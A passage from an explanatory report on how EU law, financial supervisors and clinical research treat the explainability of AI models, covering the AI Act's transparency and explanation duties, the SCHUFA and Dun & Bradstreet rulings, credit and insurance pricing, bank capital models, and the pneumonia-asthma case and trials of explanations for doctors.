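| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Output that the deployer can interpret, and instructions | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
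| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to the deployer's staff | The means to monitor, interpret and overrule the system | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the Digital Omnibus did not change that date. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply only from December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in use before the new rules apply, unless someone significantly changes the design afterwards. Read literally, these provisions mean that a borrower refused a loan today cannot rely on Article 86 and has to use the GDPR.

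The exemption could last well beyond 2027. A lender that installs its network in November 2027 and does not change its design would not have to give applicants an explanation under the Act. Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, however, and it is unclear whether retraining on new loans counts as a significant change of design. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

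The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for those products. Makers of medical devices do not yet know how much of either article will apply to them.

There is also no official guidance on how transparent a high-risk system must be. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give practical examples of what is and is not high-risk. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), states that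 the guidelines are not binding and that separate ones will cover the requirements for high-risk systems. Only those separate guidelines could clarify what "sufficiently transparent" means. The Commission has adopted its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, but they concern Article 50, not the requirements for high-risk systems.

Some national bodies have moved faster. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center for businesses that receive requests under Article 86. Neither document can bind courts or authorities in other countries, so a bank that lends in several member states may face different expectations.

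Harmonised standards would help more. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The EU cited the delay in preparing the standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until the standards bodies finish their drafts, each provider has to work out for itself what degree of transparency is appropriate.

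### Two readings of the Act

On one reading, the AI Act carries the context sentence into law. Its risk categories follow the principle of regulatory proportionality, which *Explainability in AI Policies* connected to the guidelines. Under these categories, a lender owes its customers much more than a shop that recommends shoes, which owes very little. Article 14 also makes the necessary oversight depend on risk and context, but it adds the system's autonomy and does not mention the consequences of a wrong output.

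Others see a weaker version of explicability, which mainly produces instructions for deployers. AlgoSoc's legal commentary *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the Commission's original proposal regulated the companies that make and use AI but gave no individual rights to the people affected. The right to an explanation, for which BEUC had campaigned, was added later. The commentary welcomes it but has reservations about its practical impact.

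The case for the second reading is stronger for Articles 13 and 14. Neither article entitles a person who might want to contest a decision to any information, so she depends on the deployer, which can explain only what it knows. Article 86 partly fills this gap with a legal right, which the guidelines do not provide, but it does not help a patient whose diagnosis came from a medical device outside Annex III.

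Under both readings, the provider can still choose a black box. The Act's closest equivalent to the checklist's question about simpler models is the technical documentation, where a provider must record its main design choices and any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements. An authority can use that file to ask why a software company sold a neural network when a scorecard might have worked as well, but the Act gives a refused borrower no right to see the file.

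## Models that score borrowers and price insurance

The AI Act classifies credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but what a refused borrower can learn today depends more on data protection law, consumer credit law and how financial supervisors interpret their rules. The borrower wants to know why the lender refused her and what would have changed the result. The lender's staff have to judge whether the model's estimate makes sense before they risk money on it. A supervisor looks at the whole loan book, because a bank that misjudges thousands of borrowers can fail.

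### A scorecard with two inputs

An invented scorecard shows what each of them can get from a simple model. It estimates the log-odds of default from two inputs:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.9 × missed payments + 1.2 × share of available credit used

An applicant has missed two payments and uses 80% of the credit on her cards. Her total is −3.0 + 1.8 + 0.96 = −0.24, which converts to a default risk of 1/(1 + e^0.24), or 44%. The lender refuses anyone above 30%, so it refuses her.

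Her two missed payments added 1.8 to her total and her credit use added 0.96, so the lender can truthfully give the missed payments as the main reason. That ranking compares her with someone who has no missed payments and no card debt. Compared with a customer who has missed one payment and has no card debt, her extra missed payment accounts for 0.9 and her credit use for 0.96, so credit use becomes the main reason. A lender that ranks its reasons should therefore say whom it is comparing the borrower with.

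The lender can find out what would have changed the result by putting other values into the formula:

| Missed payments | Share of credit used | Log-odds | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | −0.24 | 44.0% | Refused |
| 1 | 80% | −1.14 | 24.2% | Approved |
| 2 | 29% | −0.85 | 29.9% | Approved |
| 1 | 100% | −0.90 | 28.9% | Approved |
| 3 | 0% | −0.30 | 42.6% | Refused |

She would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. This is useful if the record is wrong, but she cannot undo a payment she really missed. In that case she needs the other counterfactual, which is to reduce her credit use to 29%. On cards with a combined limit of €5,000, that means repaying €2,550 of the €4,000 she owes.

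The last two rows of the table show a rule that isn't obvious from the formula. The lender approves everyone with zero or one missed payments, however much credit they use, and refuses everyone with three or more, even if they owe nothing. It approves people with exactly two only if their credit use is 29% or lower. An applicant can understand this rule without knowing what a logarithm is.

The loan officer needs to know the same rule and what the scorecard leaves out. If the applicant missed both payments while she was in hospital, the officer may reasonably decide that the missed payments are a weaker sign of future default than usual. The supervisor will ask which loans the lender used to estimate the weights, whether about 44 in 100 borrowers with this score actually default, and whether that would still be true in a recession.

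If the lender discloses its formula, the applicant could also reach 29% by persuading her bank to raise her card limit to about €13,800, which would make her look safer without reducing her debt. Lenders therefore have some reason to keep their formulas secret, even apart from concerns about competitors.

### The same refusal from an opaque model

The lender could instead use a neural network with 60 inputs that also puts the applicant at 44%. When staff rerun her application with one missed payment, the estimate falls to 24%. They can send her a letter with the same counterfactual as before, and it will be just as true.

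The difference appears when the borrower asks a second question, such as whether repaying half her debt would be enough. The lender has to run the network again to answer each new question, because it knows only the cases it has tested and not the rule that connects them. If there were only two inputs, with six possible numbers of missed payments and 101 whole percentages, a computer could list all 606 combinations. But the network has 60 inputs, and even if each were a yes-or-no answer, there would be more than a billion billion combinations. The loan officer is also worse off, because she cannot tell whether the network has already allowed for the stay in hospital through some other input.

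People have long disputed whether black-box models give lenders enough extra accuracy to justify their opacity. FICO, the American company behind a widely used credit score, helped run a competition on explainable machine learning, with results announced in December 2018. Entrants received data on applicants for home equity credit and were asked to build a black box and explain it. A Duke University team that included Cynthia Rudin instead submitted an interpretable model, which by Rudin's account came close to the best black box in accuracy. The competition used only one dataset, and the account comes from a participant who had a position to defend.

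Later literature has not settled whether complex credit models predict better than interpretable ones. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) generally assume that complex models can perform better. But they also cite doubts, from a report involving Canada's financial supervisor, about whether complex models always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. They also cite a proposal in a 2025 working paper to constrain a credit model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

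### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency instead of calculating one. This could leave nobody obliged to explain a refusal to the applicant, because the agency had not made the decision and the bank did not know how the agency had reached the score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed much of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

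A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

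On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agency producing a credit score is making an automated decision about the applicant if the lender draws strongly on that score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. It also relied on a finding by the referring court in Wiesbaden that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases.

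The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand information about the logic from the agency, and the bank generally would not have it to give. After the ruling, an agency whose scores play this role needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce them, and it must give the applicant meaningful information about how it produced them.

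OQ had not yet won her case. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had been decisive in her refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for it.

The ruling makes an agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. If a bank follows the score in almost all cases, the agency clearly falls under Article 22. The judges did not say whether following it in 70% of cases would be enough, and an agency may not know how often its customers follow its scores.

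The reasoning also applies less certainly to a lender's own model. A loan officer who always follows the model's estimate is in much the same position as the banks that relied on SCHUFA's scores. But the judges were worried about an applicant caught between a lender and a separate scoring company, and a lender that builds its own scorecard has all the information itself.

### What the applicant must be able to understand

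SCHUFA established who owes an explanation, and a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month established what the explanation must contain. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told CK her score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that she could not understand from this how the company had arrived at the score. The company provided no further information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, decided that the company had done enough.

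The invented scorecard shows why the answer was unhelpful. If both its weights were 1.0, the applicant's two missed payments would add 2.0 and her credit use only 0.8. A factor's influence depends on its value and units as well as its weight. Even a customer who knew each factor's influence would not know what score she needed.

CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company also had to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

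Under the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025, a person whose credit is assessed automatically can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result such as a credit profile (quoted by datenschutz notizen). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Telling them how far different data would have led to a different result could be appropriate. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

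The CJEU's conclusion is close to the guidelines' argument that people need an explanation to contest a decision, but it is binding. The court also reasoned that the right to information exists so that people can use their rights to state their view and contest the decision.

A lender could not satisfy the ruling by sending the applicant only the formula with its −3.0, 0.9 and 1.2, because she would also need her own two values, the cut-off and some help with the log-odds. The rule about zero, one, two or three missed payments would be more useful to her, and it fits in a short letter. A layperson still needs an explanation of an interpretable model, but a correct one is much easier to write when the model is interpretable.

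The judgment does not ban opaque models, since a lender can produce the kind of counterfactual information the judges suggested for them too. The words "actually applied" may cause more difficulty. A post-hoc method such as LIME describes a simplified copy of the network, and an applicant could argue that the principles in the copy are not the ones the lender applied to her. Nobody put this argument to the judges, so it is uncertain whether it would succeed.

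The judgment's standard is no less demanding for small contracts, even though a contract for €10 a month is closer to the guidelines' shopping example than to parole. Severity matters under the GDPR only as a threshold, since Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Someone whose case passes that threshold is entitled to an explanation she can understand, and the lender cannot shorten it on the grounds that she lost little.

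### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold any further information from CK. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret, which supported the company's position.

The CJEU rejected that rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's protected data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Data protection authorities' staff have a duty of professional secrecy, which should make it harder for a company to object to giving them the information.

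CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss note on the ruling, interprets the ruling as letting the company keep its algorithm secret as long as it explains it. Most cases will probably end that way, but this goes slightly too far as a general rule, since an authority could conclude that an applicant needs some of the details. Disclosing the expert's list of other people's scores would be hard to justify because it contains data about strangers, but disclosing the applicant's own values to her doesn't raise that problem.

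The procedure protects applicants by preventing a company from judging its own claim to secrecy, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to return to Vienna. The guidelines ask for a timely explanation, and CK would have needed hers while she still wanted the phone contract.

### The new right in consumer credit law

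Since 20 November 2026, the EU's second Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) has given borrowers another way to question a lender's check on whether they can repay. If the check involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to human intervention, including "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and of the logic and risks involved. The consumer can also state their own view and ask the lender to review its decision.

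The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it also covers refusals in which a loan officer looked at the scorecard's 44% and then decided for herself. The applicant therefore does not have to prove that the officer merely followed the score. The directive treats the explanation as part of human intervention, so it also seems to require a person at the lender who can give the explanation, not just a standard printout.

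The European Commission named the transparency of machine-learning assessments as one of the concerns behind its proposal, but the resulting text does not specify which kind of model lenders should use or define "clear and comprehensible". A court could well borrow the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case, since the text and the law interpreted in that case both refer to the logic of automated processing.

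The directive takes context into account in its rules on data. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the information a lender uses must be necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit. It does not have to include sensitive data such as health records, and social networks do not count as an external source. A lender should therefore collect less about someone who wants a small loan. The provision on explanations has no similar scale, so an applicant can ask for reasons whatever the amount.

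A directive works only through national law. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) notes that member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary rules and had to apply them a year later. A borrower who wants an explanation from a private bank has to rely on her country's version of the rules, so a late or careless version weakens her position. The new rules also exclude most credit agreements that already existed on 20 November 2026.

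### Four levels of explanation in France

Financial supervisors had begun to grade explanations well before these rulings. In June 2020 the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, published a discussion document based on workshops with companies. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, cite the 2019 guidelines on ethics and propose four levels:

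1. Observation covers what an algorithm is for and, in outline, how it works.
2. Justification gives the reasons for a result, possibly with counterfactuals.
3. Approximation describes the model's workings through a structural analysis or post-hoc methods.
4. Replication shows that the model works correctly, through a line-by-line review of the code and a full examination of the data and parameters.

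The level describes the explanation, not the model. A lender using the hypothetical scorecard could give a level 1 explanation by saying only that it predicts default from two inputs, or a level 4 explanation by letting a reviewer examine its code and loan records. The required level depends on who receives the explanation and on the risk of letting AI take over the task.

The document applies the scale to four uses of AI:

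| Use of AI | Customer or daily user | Management or internal control | Auditor or validation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing compensation for an insurance claim | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Prefilling an insurance quote | 2 | 3 | 3 (internal audit) |
| Calculating an institution's solvency margin | – | 2 | 4 |
| Raising alerts for the freezing of assets | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This is much more definite than the context sentence, and an insurer could put it into practice. However, Dupont and colleagues base the customer's level 1 in the first row on "operational risk (customer satisfaction)", which is a risk to the insurer. A family whose house has burned down may depend on the compensation, and under the guidelines' test the severity of an error for them should count. Level 1 would then look too low, because it would tell them that an algorithm had proposed the sum but not why.

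The table has no row for consumer credit, although one workshop examined a banking group's own credit-scoring models. The 2025 ruling now partly fills this gap for refused borrowers. Where the GDPR right applies, an applicant must be able to understand how a lender used her data. She needs at least a justification for that, so level 1 would no longer be enough.

Dupont and colleagues call their scale an oversimplification. They list seven properties of a good explanation, including accuracy, brevity and whether someone can act on it, which the scale combines into one number. They doubt that any explanation can have all seven. The applicant's letter would do well on brevity and usefulness, while a validator's report would do well on accuracy and completeness. This difference is a better reason to give the two readers different texts than the idea that one of them deserves a lower level of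 explanation.

Dupont and colleagues observe that staff may feel more responsible when they contradict an algorithm than when they confirm its output, so a loan officer with full authority to overrule a score may seldom do so. They also note that when a lender retrains a model, the same application can produce a different result. A borrower who repays €2,550 on the advice in her refusal letter may then find that the new version has a lower limit. Dupont and colleagues recommend keeping every version, which lets the lender explain the old refusal but does not oblige it to honour the advice.

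The ACPR's guidelines suggest that auditors build a challenger model, a second model to compare with the one under review. Télécom Paris' *The ACPR’s guidelines on explainability* describes this as an innovative way to examine black boxes and compares the guidelines' graded approach to that of Beaudouin and colleagues. If the challenger is a scorecard, the supervisor can also use the comparison to measure how much accuracy the bank gains from its opaque model.

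### A €200 increase in a driver's premium

In December 2018 the expert group promised a tailored checklist for insurance premiums, but it never published one. The closest equivalent is now EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). EIOPA is the EU authority that coordinates national insurance supervisors, and it issued the opinion to them on 6 August 2025. The opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor lists as high-risk, so it includes motor and home insurance but not life and health pricing. It interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties.

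An insurer should first assess how much a system could affect customers and the company itself, then choose measures proportionate to that effect. The criteria include the severity of an error, the number of customers affected, how many of them are vulnerable, how independently the system acts, and whether the law makes the insurance compulsory. The AAE (2025), the association of Europe's actuaries, had also raised consumer vulnerability in the consultation on the draft. Motor insurance rates high on several of these criteria because drivers must buy it and one pricing model may apply to millions of them.

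EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain a system's outcomes meaningfully and mentions several ways to do so. An insurer can use an explainable algorithm instead of a black box. It can set prices with a traditional model and use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune it. It can also apply LIME or SHAP to a complex model, provided it documents and addresses these methods' limitations.

The opinion also allows extra human oversight and better data governance in place of a full explanation, much as the guidelines allow audits and records. But it does so for uses where there are "no suitable alternatives", and its examples are systems that process images, videos or text. Insurance prices usually depend on tabular data, such as a driver's age and past claims, so a motor insurer would find it harder to argue that it had no alternative. EIOPA is stricter here than the guidelines, which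 let an organisation choose a black box and then compensate for it.

Supervisors and auditors should receive a comprehensive account of how the system works. A customer who asks should learn, in simple language, how the system influenced a decision that materially affected her. The opinion does not specify whether "influence" means a list of factors, a sum in euros or a counterfactual.

For example, an insurer might multiply a base price of €400 by 1.25 for a driver's recent accident and by 1.20 for a postcode with many thefts, which gives €600. The driver can see that she would pay €480 without the accident and €500 without the postcode surcharge. She can check the accident record and ask another insurer whether it prices her postcode differently.

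By comparison, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote a model explanation from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which a customer learns that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. She cannot tell from these figures whether her driving history raised or lowered the price, or by how much. The percentages might satisfy EIOPA's wording, but they give her almost nothing to dispute.

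EIOPA points out in its opinion that insurers need proportionate controls for mathematical models whether or not these count as AI. It quotes Commission guidelines under which some systems based on long-established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The invented credit scorecard is a logistic regression. If the exclusion covers it, the lender avoids the Act's duties by choosing a simple model, and the applicant loses the Act's right to an explanation. She would keep her rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, which do not depend on that definition.

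EIOPA plans to examine in August 2027 how national supervisors have applied the opinion. Until then, drivers in some countries may receive fuller answers than drivers in others.

### Models that determine a bank's capital

Banks also use default estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank can use its own model for this with a regulator's approval, but if the model underestimates risk, the bank will hold too little capital. The bank's managers, its validators and the supervisor need to understand the model, while no individual needs an explanation of the result.

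The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote in 2001 that a "black box" that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in its ratings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that supervisors have since become more flexible, and that Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. In 2023, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, described a trade-off between performance and explainability and asked banks to balance the two by avoiding unnecessary complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could make developers justify a complex model by showing how far it outperforms simpler ones in various scenarios.

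Machine learning models have difficulty meeting some existing standards. The Dutch central bank and markets authority noted in 2024 that capital models must give results that are "plausible and intuitive", but AI can produce counter-intuitive estimates that turn out to be better. A validator would immediately reject the invented scorecard if it had a negative weight on missed payments. If a network showed a similar effect, the validator could not easily tell whether it was an error or a real pattern. It might be real if, for example, people who missed a payment long ago have since become careful.

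Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also found that the model risk rules they reviewed in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. A bank has to examine riskier models more closely, and being hard to explain makes a model riskier. The problem is worse when firms buy their models from other companies. In a 2024 British survey, half the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. The Emirati central bank considers a bought-in model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it.

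As a compromise, the paper proposes that supervisors set standards of explainability according to how critical a use is. They could partly waive these standards for a complex model that is unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones, provided it is only slightly less explainable. The bank would also need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, close monitoring and a mechanism that automatically stops the model in extreme conditions. Banks cannot rely on this proposal as a standard, because it represents only the views of the paper's four authors.

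For capital models, they suggest limiting opaque models to certain types of loan or applying a stricter output floor, which sets a minimum capital requirement regardless of the model's result. Suppose the standard method gives a requirement of €80 million and a bank's neural network gives only €50 million. With a floor of 75% of the standard figure, the bank must hold €60 million. The floor doesn't make the network easier to understand, but it gives the bank €10 million more to absorb losses if the network is wrong.

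A capital floor is a reasonable substitute for an explanation when the harm is a capital shortfall spread over thousands of loans. But a floor, a stability test or an automatic stop would not help the applicant with two missed payments. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules on model risk do not explicitly cover what a firm owes the customers affected by a model. If a bank uses the same network to set its capital and to refuse loans, a supervisor could waive part of the explanation the bank owes the supervisor, but not the explanation it owes the applicant under the GDPR.

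## Models that predict illness and guide care

A bank can hold extra capital in case its model is wrong, but a hospital has no comparable protection if a model rates a dying patient as low-risk and staff send her home. Because the guidelines tie the need for explicability to the context and the severity of the consequences of an error, clinical models should need a high degree of it. But severe consequences are also a reason to want the most accurate model available, which in medicine may be one nobody can explain.

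*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists uses of medical AI, including diagnosing breast cancer and melanoma, adjusting drug doses and predicting how patients will respond to chemotherapy. Post-hoc methods dominate the clinical AI now in use, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*. Typical examples are heat maps laid over scans and SHAP values for a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

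### Why asthma looked protective

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to treat at home. A neural network predicted deaths best, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. Another model, made of readable rules, had learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The network had probably learned this too, and nobody could read it to find out what else it had learned.

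Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model with pairwise terms. The data covered 14,199 patients, according to *Interpretable machine learning* (2019). The model's term for asthma was negative, and anyone who looked at its chart could see that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk.

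Doctors know that asthma raises the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the records were misleading because doctors acted on that knowledge. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that on an ordinary ward 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 11% of those without it. Doctors therefore give the asthma patients intensive treatment at once, and only 6% of them die. The records then show a death rate of 6% for asthma patients and 11% for everyone else. A model trained on them subtracts 0.66 from the log-odds of death for anyone with asthma.

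If a hospital used this model to choose patients for treatment at home, those with asthma would be among the first sent home. If care at home is no better than on an ordinary ward, at least 150 out of every 1,000 of them would die instead of 60.

The usual test of a model would miss this. Developers set some records aside before training and check the predictions against them, but the asthma patients in those records also had intensive treatment, so the model's prediction that 6% would die matches the records. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) calls the asthma result an erroneous outcome that the researchers recognised and corrected. The prediction was actually right for patients whom doctors treat as before, but wrong for the hospital's decision because that decision would have changed the treatment.

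### Two ways to repair the model

The simplest repair is to set the asthma term to zero. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing additive models by hand, does this with a pneumonia model and calls the edit conservative, since asthma arguably should raise the predicted risk. In the invented example, the edited model would predict an 11% risk for asthma patients, which is better than 6% but still too low for a patient who would face a 15% risk without intensive treatment.

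*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, adding the missing factor to the data and retraining the model. With a variable for intensive treatment, the model might learn that asthma adds 0.36 to the log-odds and the treatment subtracts 1.02. The sum is still −0.66, but the hospital can now estimate the risk for a patient with asthma who does not get the treatment.

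This works only if the records vary enough in who received aggressive care. *Interpretable machine learning* states that all the asthma patients received it. If nobody else had, the model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care, because any two numbers adding up to −0.66 would fit equally well. Other patients presumably received intensive treatment too, but mostly because they were very ill, so the retrained model may underestimate how much the treatment helps. If so, its chart will be easy to read but will show the wrong number for the treatment.

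*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022) proposes predicting a patient's likely treatment together with the risk, so that doctors can see what treatment the risk score assumes. A doctor who reads "6% risk, assuming intensive treatment" is much less likely to send the patient home than one who reads only "6% risk".

Editing a model by hand can also go wrong. The pneumonia model in *Interpretability, Then What?* showed a sudden rise in risk for patients in their eighties, and the editors smoothed the curve between the ages of 81 and 87. They note that finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments and analysis. If the risk rose because doctors treated the very old less intensively, smoothing the curve would hide a difference in care that the hospital should know about.

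### What the pneumonia case proves

The case shows that a model can do well on its test data and still be dangerous to use, and that people with medical knowledge can sometimes see the danger by reading the model. It is a strong reason to include the question in the guidelines' pilot checklist about trying the simplest and most interpretable model.

The asthma example is weaker evidence against black boxes than people often think. A computer can run every patient's record through a neural network twice, once with asthma and once without, and do the same for each of the other inputs. This would very likely have exposed the asthma pattern. Patterns that depend on a combination of inputs are harder to find in a network, while an additive model has no such hidden combinations. For example, a network might treat asthma as protective only in patients over 70 with normal blood pressure, and nobody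 would find that without thinking to look.

The chart showed a negative number for asthma, and the researchers had to work out why. Later accounts differ in how sure they are that aggressive care was the reason. *Interpretable machine learning* states it as fact, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* calls it likely, and *Interpretability, Then What?* says it could be the reason. The number stood out because every doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. A false pattern in an obscure blood test might have been mistaken for a discovery.

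The case also concerns a table of patient records, so it proves little about models that read scans.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

Caruana and colleagues examined a whole model before anyone used it. A doctor at work sees one patient and one output, usually in a hurry, so showing that explanations help her requires a different kind of evidence.

The best-known experiment is a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital clinicians in the United States read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases they saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model, and in others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example so that it diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was old. Some clinicians,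 chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

The accurate model slightly improved the clinicians' diagnoses, and the biased one made them clearly worse. The heat maps did not significantly reduce that harm, even though the biased model's maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to distrust the prediction, but evidently most clinicians did not draw that conclusion.

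This is strong evidence against using heat maps as a safeguard, but weaker evidence against explanations in general. The study tested only one type of explanation, on imaginary patients. A short text such as "the model relied mainly on the patient's age" might have done better. *To explain or not to explain?* cites other experimental evidence, in line with Jabbour's study, that explanations may not make people more likely to follow a system and may even make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

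Many trials of AI advice leave out explanations. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital read 16 vignettes in January 2021. Half also saw an AI system's list of the ten most likely diagnoses, which included the correct one in eight of the 16 cases. Including so many wrong lists is a good way to study misplaced trust, though a doctor may become more suspicious of a system that fails half the time than of one that fails once in twenty. With 11 physicians in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference between them.

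*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a larger trial. Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, proposed a plan, and could then consult an AI system. The researchers randomly varied whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman, to see whether this affected decisions. This design can show how advice changes a doctor's plan, but no group received the same advice without reasons, so it can't show whether the reasons help.

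An explanation can make doctors distrust good advice along with bad, so counting caught errors is not enough either. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, doctors follow 90% of its correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 80% and 50%. They now catch ten more of the system's errors but reject 90 more correct recommendations. If a doctor is wrong whenever she rejects correct advice and right whenever she rejects wrong advice, total errors rise from 150 to 230. A useful explanation has to make doctors more sceptical specifically of wrong advice, and a trial can test this only if it includes both correct and wrong advice.

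### Ghassemi's critique

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. When a heat map highlights the heart on an X-ray, the network may have responded to the heart's size or to a pacemaker wire lying across it, and the map doesn't show which. Doctors interpret the map using their own medical reasoning and tend to assume that the network reasoned as they would.

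Post-hoc methods also make errors, so a doctor who is unsure about a prediction must then judge whether the explanation is right as well. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that hospitals should rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places, rather than demand explanations of individual outputs. They still considered explanation methods useful for developers looking for faults and auditors studying a model's general behaviour.

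Later research has supported much of this assessment. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, finds that post-hoc explanations are unstable, only loosely faithful to the model and poorly tested in clinics. It warns that many of them may make interpretation more uncertain. Doctors most need an explanation to be right when a model is used with patients or equipment unlike those in its training data, and the review notes that this is when people turn to post-hoc explanations.

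*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even approximate explanations can help clinicians. The argument is more convincing for tabular data than for images. If a nurse learns that a sepsis alarm depended mostly on a heart rate of 180, she can look at the patient and find that a sensor has come loose. The explanation is useful here as long as it correctly identifies the input that mattered, even if it doesn't describe the whole model faithfully.

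The pneumonia case shows that validation cannot fully replace examining the model itself. The asthma pattern would have passed validation on past patients, as well as a test at another hospital whose doctors also treated asthma patients intensively. Only a trial in which the model's predictions changed patients' care could have revealed the mistake, and by then some asthma patients would have been sent home. This is a reason to use interpretable models and the audits that Ghassemi and colleagues themselves endorsed, but not to show doctors heat maps.

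*To explain or not to explain?* collects further arguments against requiring explanations. Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer, in which case no explanation could satisfy them all. Doctors may also mistake a correlation for a cause. Interpretable models carry this risk too, since a doctor who trusted the asthma chart would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### What device law requires

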